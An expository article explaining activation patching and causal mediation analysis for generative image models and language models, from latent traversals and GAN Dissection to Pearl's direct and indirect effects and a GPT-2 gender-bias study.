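# Activation patching and causal mediation analysis in generative models

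## How generative models work and why intervening on them differs from intervening on a classifier

Activation patching and causal mediation analysis are methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given feature of its output. In both, the experimenter changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. They are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as an attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation from its neurons, layers and connections. Researchers developed the methods mostly on language models. Their use on models that produce images, sound or reconstructed data is newer, and *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) says that such models have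 received very little attention so far.

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, the multipliers that connect one layer to the next, which then stay fixed. The numbers each layer produces for a given input are called activations. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one score per label. A generative model produces data, such as an image, a sound, or a row of a table.

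### Three families of generative model

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder takes a data point x and outputs two numbers for each latent variable, that is, for each coordinate of the model's internal code: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. These two numbers (the variance is σ²) describe a bell curve over the values that the variable might have for this particular x, the approximate posterior. The model draws a value from the curve by computing

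z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder turns the full list of drawn values back into an image. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder gives the original x a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the posterior q(z | x) lies from the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution that the designer chooses in advance. For a single latent variable, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a variable that has those values for every input carries no information about the input. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the term is about 2.3. Training therefore moves a variable's posterior away from the prior only when the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the increase in the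 KL term. A variable whose posterior always matches the prior is likely to have little effect on the decoder's output. To make a new image, the user skips the encoder, draws z from the prior and decodes it.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) presents a generative adversarial network (GAN) as a game between a generator, which turns a random latent vector z into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator is trained to push its estimate towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones, while the generator is trained to raise the estimate on generated images. Ideally, the generated images end up following the same distribution as the training data, and the discriminator can do no better than estimate ½ for every image. The trained generator makes an image in a single pass. A plain GAN has no encoder to map a given photograph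 back to its z, so experiments normally start from a randomly drawn z and the image it produces.

Diffusion models build an image out of noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that they could reach high image quality. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes noise into it:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to T, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_T is almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε; its training error is the squared distance between the predicted and true noise. Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a scaled portion of that prediction and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh random noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with the same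 weights in all of them.

In a text-to-image model the prompt also has to reach the picture. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, fed such vectors into the denoising network through cross-attention layers. There each position in the image has a query vector, and each token has a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a query, the layer computes

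M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = MV

Softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The entry M_ij is the weight of token j at image position i, and each position receives a weighted average of the value vectors. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues plotted these weights as maps in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) and found that the weight at the pixels of a bear falls on the word "bear".

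Rombach and colleagues also moved the denoising out of pixel space. An autoencoder first compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image system used in many later experiments, has this design. Its text encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023).

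Most text-to-image systems add guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. In the version of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt c and one with an empty placeholder, and the sampler combines them:

guided prediction = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

*Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) writes the same rule with γ = 1 + w. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at γ = 1 the model samples without guidance, and above 1 each step also moves away from what the model would have generated without a prompt. If w = 6 and an experimenter alters an activation only in the pass that receives the prompt, any resulting change in that pass's prediction is multiplied by seven in the guided prediction.

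### What an intervention is

An intervention sets a quantity in the model to a chosen value while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Without intervening, one can only observe the model and look for correlations, such as an internal unit whose activation is high wherever the generated picture contains a tree. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, searched for such units in image generators and warned that a unit may correlate strongly with an object without causing it. Later layers might give the unit almost no weight and produce the tree from other units that are active at the same time. Forcing the unit to zero and checking whether the tree is still there shows whether the tree in that image depends on the unit. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, make the general point that a method that considers only correlations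 cannot estimate how altering a component would change the output.

The case for intervening is stronger in a generator than in a classifier. A classifier can discard information as it goes, so we learn something when we find that a late layer still contains the position of a tree. In the generators that Bau and colleagues studied, the layers after any given layer compute the whole picture from its activations. Those activations must therefore contain the information about every tree in the picture, and we learn nothing by confirming that they do. The activations alone don't show which of the layer's units the later layers use to draw a tree.

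According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), interpretability studies that call their methods causal typically mean that they give a component an activation it would not naturally take on that input. There are several places to do this, and Roy and colleagues combine four kinds of intervention in their work on variational autoencoders:

- Changing the input means altering one property of the data point or prompt, such as the colour of an object, and recording what changes further on.
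- Changing a latent variable means overwriting one coordinate of the code and decoding the result.
- Patching an activation means copying an internal activation from one run of the model, the donor run, into another, the recipient run.
- Mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of an input change passes through a chosen component and how much bypasses it.

Patching and mediation analysis overlap. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls patching a variant of mediation analysis, and Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, identify the quantity patching estimates as the natural indirect effect. They find that this quantity includes both the effect through the chosen component and interaction effects, which measure how much that component's effect depends on the states of other components. The term "patch" is also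 used loosely. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) reserves it for activations taken from another run, making it a synonym of "interchange intervention", but notes that other papers also apply it to ablations, which replace an activation with zero or another uninformative value.

### Noise, repetition and the case of language models

An experiment is simpler to set up on a classifier than on a model that generates images. With a classifier, the same photograph always produces the same scores, the network runs once, and the effect of an intervention is the change in one label's score.

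Sampling is random, so two runs differ even without an intervention. Hertz and colleagues report that two random seeds give drastically different pictures for the same prompt. (A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same noise.) An experimenter who compares an altered run with an unaltered one must therefore use the same noise in both, or the measured difference will mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of different noise. For a GAN, this means reusing z. For a variational autoencoder, it means reusing ε, or decoding the mean μ without noise. For a diffusion model with the sampler of Ho and colleagues, it means reusing both the starting noise and the fresh noise of every later step.

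When the noise is fixed, a difference between two outputs can be attributed to the intervention, but that difference can still be large. Hertz and colleagues generated a picture of a lemon cake, then kept the seed and changed the kind of cake in the prompt. The new pictures had a completely different structure. When the researchers also copied the cross-attention maps from the original run into the new one, which is a form of patching, the new pictures kept the original layout. This suggests that layout depends on how image and text interact during generation as well as on the seed, though the evidence is a set of example images without a quantitative measure. A result from one seed also describes only one picture, so a general claim requires averaging over many seeds.

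Repetition raises a different difficulty. In a classifier, "layer 5" names one event. In a diffusion model with 1,000 steps the same layer runs 1,000 times, or 2,000 with guidance, and every run works on what the earlier ones left behind. The experimenter has to decide at which steps to intervene, and the decision affects the result. Hertz and colleagues found that the early steps already determine the composition of the picture. They varied the share of steps at which they copied the attention maps of the original. With no copying, nothing guaranteed that any of the original content would survive; with copying at every step, a picture whose new prompt said "car" came out as a bicycle. A statement that a layer "controls" some property is thus incomplete until it names the steps. (Treating the loop as a causal graph, with one copy of each layer per step, is the usual way to make this precise.)

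Language models are generative too. They write text one token at a time, running the same network for each token and usually picking the token at random from a distribution. Yet Roy and colleagues classify transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, as "discriminative" models, a term for models that assign labels. This is wrong as a description of the architecture, but it fits how patching studies have used it. For each measurement, such a study typically runs the model once, on a sentence that stops just before the informative word, and compares the scores of two candidate continuations. In the indirect-object task, which Vaidvanathan and Arbour re-examine in the language model GPT-2, the candidates are two names that the sentence has already mentioned. The experimenter samples no tokens, and the vocabulary serves as the list of labels. If the experimenter instead let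 the model write a page and studied how a patch changed it, all the difficulties of image models would apply.

### Choosing an outcome measure

A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, none of which is a score for "tree". To measure the size of an intervention's effect, the experimenter first has to choose an outcome measure, a number computed from the output.

Pixel distance, the sum or average of the squared differences between two images' pixels, is the measure that takes the least computation. Roy and colleagues use a squared distance like this for variational autoencoders. It requires no second model or list of concepts, and it registers any change. But it weights every pixel equally, and Rombach and colleagues point out that most of the bits in a digital image encode details that people cannot perceive. They also avoided training their autoencoder on pixel distance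 alone because doing so produces blurry images, which suggests that two images can be close in pixel distance without looking alike to people.

CLIP-Score measures how well an image fits a caption. CLIP turns each of them into a vector, and the score, in the form that *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives, is

CLIP-Score = 2.5 · max(cos(caption, image), 0)

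where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, found that it agreed with human judgments of captions better than the existing measures did, and that it was weaker on news captions, which need background knowledge. They tested it as a way of grading captions. A patching study on a text-to-image model keeps the caption and varies the image, so the agreement they found does not carry over automatically. And the score covers only what the caption mentions.

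A segmentation network labels every pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to. Bau and colleagues used one with 336 object classes to count tree pixels before and after an intervention. Segmentation is the most specific of the automatic measures because it can show that the trees disappeared while the buildings remained. It cannot detect changes outside the network's classes, such as a shift in mood or painting style. The network may also mislabel the odd pictures that interventions sometimes produce, because it learned from ordinary photographs.

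Human judges can notice changes that nobody thought to measure, and their judgment is the standard for checking automatic scores. The case for CLIP-Score, for example, rests on its agreement with people. But a study that patches hundreds of components under dozens of seeds produces far more images than a panel can look at. Human judges can also be wrong. In the related field of saliency maps, which highlight the input pixels that mattered most to a classifier, Moraffah and colleagues cite work suggesting that visual assessment can mislead.

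The measures can disagree about which of two interventions had the larger effect. Suppose a picture shows a red ball in front of black and white striped wallpaper, with the ball covering 2% of the pixels and colour values running from 0 to 1. One intervention shifts the wallpaper sideways by one stripe, so every background pixel flips between black and white and the mean squared pixel difference is 0.98. Another turns the ball from pure red to pure blue, which flips two of the three colour channels on the ball alone, for a difference of 0.02 × 2/3, or about 0.013. By pixel distance, the wallpaper shift is more than seventy times as large. CLIP-Score against the caption "a red ball" should rank them the other way round, because the shifted wallpaper still fits the caption and the blue ball does not. The number of ball pixels counted by a segmentation network would not change in either case.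 A researcher looking for the component that handles the ball's colour would therefore be misled by pixel distance, and one studying the background would learn little from CLIP-Score with that caption.

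## Changing latent variables and generator units, 2016 to 2020

Researchers were intervening on image generators before they began applying causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020. By the end of 2018, they had published experiments in which they overwrote a latent variable, switched off a group of internal units, or copied activations from one generated image into another.

### Latent traversals

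A latent traversal moves one latent variable of a trained model through a range of values and decodes the result at each stop. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, used traversals to inspect variational autoencoders that they had trained with a modified objective:

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1 this is the ordinary objective. With a larger β, training moves a latent variable's posterior away from the prior only if doing so improves the reconstruction by more, so the code can hold less information about the image. A model with this objective is now called a β-VAE. Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to produce a code in which each latent variable tracks one independent property of the scene.

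Their data were 737,280 small binary images, one for every combination of three shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. The model had ten latent variables. To traverse one of them, the researchers encoded an image from the dataset and held the other nine variables at the values the encoder gave. They then varied the chosen variable from roughly −3 to 3, three standard deviations either side of the prior's mean, and decoded the results at several points to produce a row of pictures. If the heart slides from left to right along the row while its size and rotation stay the same, a viewer concludes that the variable controls horizontal position.

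With β = 4, one variable moved the shape horizontally, one moved it vertically, one changed its size and two changed its rotation. The other five variables' posteriors matched the prior. With β = 0, the code was entangled, meaning the variables did not correspond to the properties the researchers had varied. Too high a β also gave entangled codes. The well-disentangled models often produced blurry reconstructions.

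A traversal is sound evidence about the decoder, because the experimenter changes one variable and holds the rest fixed, so any change along the row comes from that variable. It is weaker evidence for a general statement, partly because each row starts from a single image and the effect might differ for another image. The sweep can also take the decoder off-distribution, to codes that the encoder would not produce on ordinary inputs. For example, the two rotation variables in the β = 4 model seem to hold the cosine and the sine of the angle. In a real image, the angle determines both values, so a cosine near 1 comes with a sine near 0. A sweep that changes only the cosine passes through pairs that match no angle, and the decoder still generates images from them.

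The range of the sweep matters for the same reason. In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025), some latent variables had a standard deviation far below 1 across the images, so a sweep from −3 to 3 would have gone well outside their usual values. The researchers instead swept each variable from 1.5 times its lowest value to 1.5 times its highest value in a batch of 128 images.

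A person judges the row by eye. Visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate such models in 2018, according to Eastwood and Williams (2018) in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, also suggested it as a way to choose β when the data have no labels. A researcher who follows that advice uses visual inspection both to select the model and to assess it.

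### Disentanglement and its scores

The viewer hopes to find disentanglement, where each latent variable responds to one factor of variation in the data, such as position or size. Several scores measure disentanglement by comparing the latent variables with the true factors. They therefore require a dataset with known factors, usually one whose images were drawn by a program.

Eastwood and Williams's DCI score stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe how to compute the disentanglement score in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They encode 10,000 images and, for each factor, fit a model made of many small decision trees that predicts the factor from the latent variables. The model gives each latent variable an importance weight for that factor. They then scale each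 latent variable's weights across all factors to sum to 1, and score the variable as 1 minus the entropy of the resulting distribution. The disentanglement score is the average of these scores, weighted by each variable's total importance.

Suppose the factors are position and size, and logarithms are to base 2. A latent variable that is useful only for predicting position has entropy 0 and scores 1. One whose importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between the factors has entropy 0.47 and scores 0.53, and one with an even split scores 0. Completeness measures how far each factor depends on a single latent variable, and informativeness is the prediction error.

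DCI requires no intervention. It measures how well one can read the factors off the encoder's output, and a latent variable can be an excellent predictor of size while its value still shifts when the object moves. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, built a score to detect this. They assume that the factors produce the image and do not cause one another, although a common cause may make them correlated. Their example is a 3D printer that can print certain shapes only in certain colours. In photographs of its products, a latent variable that tracks shape alone would appear to respond to colour. To separate the two, one has to set the colour from outside and keep the shape as it is. (Later models build a causal graph over the latent variables into the generator to represent dependence of this kind.)

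The interventional robustness score (IRS) of a latent variable, with respect to one factor, comes from these steps:

1. Fix the factor at some value and record the latent variable's average.
2. Set the other factors to every available combination of values and find the largest distance by which the latent variable departs from that average.
3. Average this largest distance over the values of the fixed factor. Call the result D.
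4. Compute D₀, the largest distance from the latent variable's overall average when no factor is fixed.

IRS = 1 − D / D₀

If a latent variable that tracks size can deviate by 0.4 when the object moves or turns, and by 2 when all factors may change, its IRS is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that no factor other than size affects it. A dataset that contains every combination of factors exactly once already includes the images needed for all four steps.

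Suter and colleagues scored five kinds of variational autoencoder. The β-TCVAE, a variant that penalises statistical dependence between latent variables, came first on IRS with 0.72 and last on the importance-based score of Eastwood and Williams with 0.16. This is partly because the model had few active latent variables and the two scores weight inactive ones differently. A single latent variable in another model, the DIP-VAE, is a clearer example of how the scores can disagree. It was in the top 18% by feature importance and the bottom 4% by IRS. On average, its value changed almost linearly with the object's size, but a change of position or orientation could still alter it a lot. IRS is strict because it uses the worst case, so one odd image can lower it. Suter and colleagues recommend using both kinds of score.

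*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that the scores disagree systematically. DCI and IRS describe only how the encoder responds to images. The traversal tests the decoder, but it had no numerical measure until 2025, when Roy and colleagues introduced Causal Effect Strength, the average change in the decoder's output as one latent variable changes.

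### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved that no training method can find the true factors from images alone without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

The argument is easy to follow with two variables. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and let a program draw a ball whose horizontal position is z₁ and whose size depends on z₂. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees:

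u₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2
u₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ are again two independent standard normal variables, with exactly the same prior as before. A second program can take u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation with

z₁ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2
z₂ = (u₂ − u₁) / √2

and draw the same ball. The two programs produce the same images with the same probabilities. But when u₁ rises by 1 and u₂ stays put, z₁ rises by 0.71 and z₂ falls by 0.71, so the ball moves to the right and shrinks. The first program's variables are disentangled with respect to position and size, and the second program's variables are entangled. A method that sees only the images has no way to tell which program made them. If the code it learns is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with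 respect to the other.

Locatello and colleagues show that the problem arises for any set of independent continuous variables, not just normal ones. One can convert each variable to a uniform variable, convert that to a normal one, rotate the set, and then convert back. Rotation leaves the normal distribution unchanged, so the new variables have the original distribution, but each of them depends on all of the old ones. Infinitely many rotations have this effect.

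The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. The standard variational autoencoder contains one such assumption. Its encoder gives each latent variable its own standard deviation but cannot represent correlations between them. If the posteriors of z₁ and z₂ have different standard deviations, the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are correlated for a given image, and this encoder cannot represent them exactly. The training objective can therefore differ between the two programs, even though the images cannot be used to tell them apart. The axes it favors may not be the ones a person would name.

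To test existing disentanglement methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods on seven datasets, each at six regularisation strengths and with 50 random seeds. The training objective alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Adding regularisation strength raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear pattern that would help to identify the good runs. Reusing the best setting from one dataset on another, with the same disentanglement metric, did not help much either. The reused setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials.

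A published traversal row in which one variable changes only the rotation shows how that model's decoder uses the variable, but it does not show that the training method reliably finds rotation. Another seed might have given a variable that mixes rotation with other factors, and someone who knew what rotation looks like may have chosen which model to show.

### GAN Dissection

Changing a GAN's latent vector is less useful, because the usual training does not tie its coordinates to single properties. Bau and colleagues instead examined the layers inside the generator. They used Progressive GANs trained on photographs of churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other places, which could already produce realistic scenes. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the picture. They call each grid a unit. The layer they used most has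 512 units.

They first looked for units that match an object. They enlarged a unit's grid to the size of the image, marked the pixels where its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the pixels that a segmentation network had labelled as, say, "table". The measure of agreement is intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

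with both counts averaged over many generated images. For each unit and object they chose the threshold that made the marked area most informative about the object's location. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit reached an IoU of 0.34 for tables that differed in colour, material and viewpoint, and 31 units of the same layer matched tables or parts of tables. In a network with 14 convolutional layers, units that match objects were common in layers 4 to 7. The first layer had almost none, and from the tenth layer on the units matched edges, colours and materials.

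Bau and colleagues also compared the automatic labels with human ones. People looked at the images that most strongly activated each of 512 units, and for 201 units at least half of their answers agreed on a word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. One of the failures showed that a unit's strongest examples can misrepresent what it usually does. People described the unit as "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but over a sample of 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings.

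#### Forcing units off and on

A match is still only a correlation. To test for causation, Bau and colleagues took a set of units U and a set of grid positions P, and split the layer's activations into the part they would overwrite and the rest. If f stands for the later layers of the generator, the three images to compare are

original: x = f(r, rest)
units off: x_off = f(0, rest)
units on: x_on = f(k, rest)

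where r is the natural activation of U at P. The constant k is the average activation of the units at positions where the object is present. Because the positions are free to choose, the experimenter can switch the units on at one spot in the sky and leave the rest of the scene alone.

Moraffah and colleagues give the general definition of an average causal effect: the expected outcome when one sets a treatment to 1, minus the expected outcome when one sets it to 0. For GAN Dissection the treatment is the set of units and the outcome is the amount of the object c that the segmentation network finds:

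δ(U → c) = E[ s_c(x_on) ] − E[ s_c(x_off) ]

The average is over random latent vectors and positions. Bau and colleagues divide s_c by the object's normal share of the image to make rare and common objects comparable. If trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, 14% with the units on and 3% with them off, the effect is (0.14 − 0.03)/0.10 = 1.1. Because the difference does not include the unaltered image, units that are needed for trees can have the same effect as units that can merely add them. Shares of 20% and 9% would also give 1.1, even though switching the units off would remove hardly any trees.

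Objects tend to depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues therefore gave every unit u a dial α_u between 0 and 1. The partial "off" image uses (1 − α_u) times the natural activation, and the partial "on" image uses α_u·k plus (1 − α_u) times the natural activation. They then looked for the dial settings that minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

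The first term rewards a large causal effect and the second keeps the dials low. The search set the initial dials from the IoU values, so units that matched the object well started high. It then adjusted the dials by gradient descent over random images and positions. For a rare object such as a door, most positions are useless for learning, so the researchers sampled positions where a door was present or would appear if they switched all units on. They then kept the 20 units with the highest dials. The chosen units depend on the object and stay the same for every image.

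#### What they could and could not change

As Bau and colleagues switched off more of the tree units, the trees in pictures of churches shrank away while the buildings remained. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the pixels of people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, about as hard as chairs were to remove from conference rooms.

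Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how much choice the generator has learned to have about whether to include an object. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, and bedrooms nearly always have windows. The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. It always removed 20 units, and an object that the generator spreads over many more units would survive that. This is plausible, since 31 units matched tables in a single layer of the dining-room generator.

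Insertion depended even more on the setting. The researchers switched on 20 door units at one grid position in various church scenes. A door appeared on buildings, with a size, orientation and style that suited the wall, but not in the sky or on trees. They followed the disturbance through the later layers and found that it grew until layer 12, and that its effect on the final layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. It remained unclear why the later layers suppress a door in the sky. In the terms of mediation analysis, the door units interact with the units around them. The average causal effect can hide this interaction, because units that draw a perfect door on every wall get a modest score if most of the positions in the average are sky and grass.

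The same technique also reduced visible defects in generated images. By looking at the ten images that activated each unit most, a person could find 20 units associated with defects in about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues switched these units off and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are closer. The distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired images to the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random units. The comparison with random units makes the result convincing because it rules out the explanation that any small ablation would help. However, the size of the gain doesn't necessarily hold for other images, because the test used images in which the defective units were highly active.

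All the measurements depend on the segmentation network, and Bau and colleagues found a case where it failed. The network detected "sky" and "ground" in distorted bedrooms generated by an older GAN. They therefore left out the units that were most active in unrealistic images.

### Copying activations between two generated images

Zero and a fixed constant are values that the experimenter imposes, and later layers may never have met them in that combination. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, took their replacement values from another run of the generator. They call the procedure hybridization:

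1. Draw two independent latent vectors z₁ and z₂, and generate an image from each.
2. Choose a layer and a subset E of its channels (the grids that Bau and colleagues call units).
3. Store the activations of E from the second run.
4. Run the generator on z₁ again, and at the chosen layer replace the activations of E with the stored ones.
5. Let the later layers finish the image.

This is activation patching, with the run on z₂ as the donor and the run on z₁ as the recipient. It differs from later practice only in its name and the choice of inputs. Language-model studies typically use a matched pair of inputs that differ in one piece of information. Besserve and colleagues drew their inputs at random, so a hybrid may inherit many properties of the donor at once.

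To measure the effect of a set of channels, they averaged over many random pairs and computed an influence map:

IM(E) = E[ | Y_hybrid − Y(z₁) | ]

Y(z₁) is the unaltered recipient image and Y_hybrid is the patched one. Subtracting them pixel by pixel gives a heat map of where these channels affect the image. Taking the absolute value keeps a change that brightens one image and darkens another from cancelling out. Like other pixel distances, the map needs no segmentation network, but it cannot show what changed at a given place.

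Besserve and colleagues then grouped the channels without labels. They computed a map for each channel, smoothed it, kept the quarter of the pixels that the channel influenced most, and used a matrix factorisation to cluster channels with similar maps. In a β-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, this produced three clusters that a viewer would call background, face and hair. Repeating the clustering on overlapping parts of the data supported the choice of three clusters. Over 90% of the channels were assigned to the same cluster each time, and agreement dropped considerably with four clusters. Swapping the face cluster put the donor's facial features under the recipient's hair, without visible seams.

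#### When a hybrid is a fair test

Every patching experiment risks creating a combination of activations that the unaltered model could not produce, and the paper's theory addresses this risk. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the unaltered generator could have produced the resulting image from some latent vector. They call a group of channels modular if every activation pattern the group can take may occur together with every pattern the remaining channels can take. Swapping the activations of a modular group is always faithful. If the group is not modular, the swapped and remaining activations are each natural on their own, but their combination may be off-distribution.

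This also gives them a different idea of disentanglement, based on whether one can change a group of internal channels alone and still get a valid image. Two properties can then be correlated in the data and still be separate in the network. They argue that statistical independence, which the coordinates of a standard latent space have, is too strict a requirement because properties of real scenes, such as skin and hair colour, are often dependent. The result of Locatello and colleagues shows that independence is also insufficient.

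The proof that clustering by influence map recovers the right groups covers a toy network with one hidden layer, and it assumes that each module has some area of the image that it alone affects. A module that alone controls the background at the image's borders would meet this assumption, but modules for two properties of the same region, such as the colour and texture of a face, would not. Some of the measured maps did spread over areas belonging to different clusters.

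#### Deeper generators

Swapping channels in a single layer was enough to produce noticeable effects in the β-VAE and a basic GAN. In BEGAN, a GAN with more layers that generates sharper faces, Besserve and colleagues got noticeable effects only when they swapped channels of the same cluster in two successive layers. So if a single-layer swap changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the swapped channels don't matter.

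BigGAN, a larger generator that takes a class label along with z, was harder still. Each of its 12 blocks receives the latent vector and label directly, and a skip connection bypasses each block. After a swap in one block, the later blocks therefore still receive the recipient's latent vector and label. Swaps in two successive layers again worked better. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear included a teddy bear in a tree and an animal with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour. Besserve and colleagues ran several image classifiers on such hybrids, and the classifiers disagreed about some of the images. This suggests that some classifiers rely more on the background and others more on the object.

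An image of a teddy bear in a tree is useful for testing a classifier, but it poses a problem for the theory. If no latent vector would make the unmodified generator produce this image, the intervention was unfaithful by the definition above, even though one purpose of the method was to extrapolate to unseen combinations. Besserve and colleagues allow that an unfaithful intervention may produce either an artefact or a sensible new combination. The influence map does not distinguish these outcomes because it measures only how much the pixels changed.

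## Mediation analysis and activation patching as developed on language models, 2020 to 2024

Besserve and colleagues patched activations between randomly drawn images. From 2020, language model researchers used matched pairs of inputs instead and took their definitions of direct and indirect effects from statistics.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, illustrates the definitions with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache take aspirin, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug is the cause X, the aspirin is the mediator Z, and recovery is the outcome Y. Let x stand for taking the drug and x* for not taking it. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes when on the drug, and Z(x*) is the amount without it. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural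 indirect effect (NIE) are

TE = E[ Y(x, Z(x)) ] − E[ Y(x*, Z(x*)) ]
NDE = E[ Y(x, Z(x*)) ] − E[ Y(x*, Z(x*)) ]
NIE = E[ Y(x*, Z(x)) ] − E[ Y(x*, Z(x*)) ]

To find the direct effect, one gives the drug but holds each patient's aspirin dose at the amount they would take without the drug. To find the indirect effect, one withholds the drug and gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The effects are "natural" because each patient's own behaviour determines the value of the mediator. For a "controlled" direct effect, everyone would instead take the same fixed dose of aspirin.

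In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In other models they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient gets the drug without the aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the drug cures the patient. The relation that always holds is

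TE(x* → x) = NIE(x* → x) − NDE(x → x*)

where the last term is the direct effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. For this patient, taking the drug away while leaving the aspirin changes recovery from 1 to 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because one would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a neural network, the experimenter can run the same model on both inputs and store every activation.

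### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to the language model GPT-2. One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". Their outcome measure was the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". For this prompt the ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. They expressed every effect as a proportional change, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

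To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron's activation at that word to its value when the word is "man". This is activation patching, with the "man" prompt as the donor run and the "nurse" prompt as the recipient run. To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

Vig and colleagues tested neurons on 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. They tested attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Much of the effect passed through a small share of the components. In GPT2-small, patching ten of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching every neuron.

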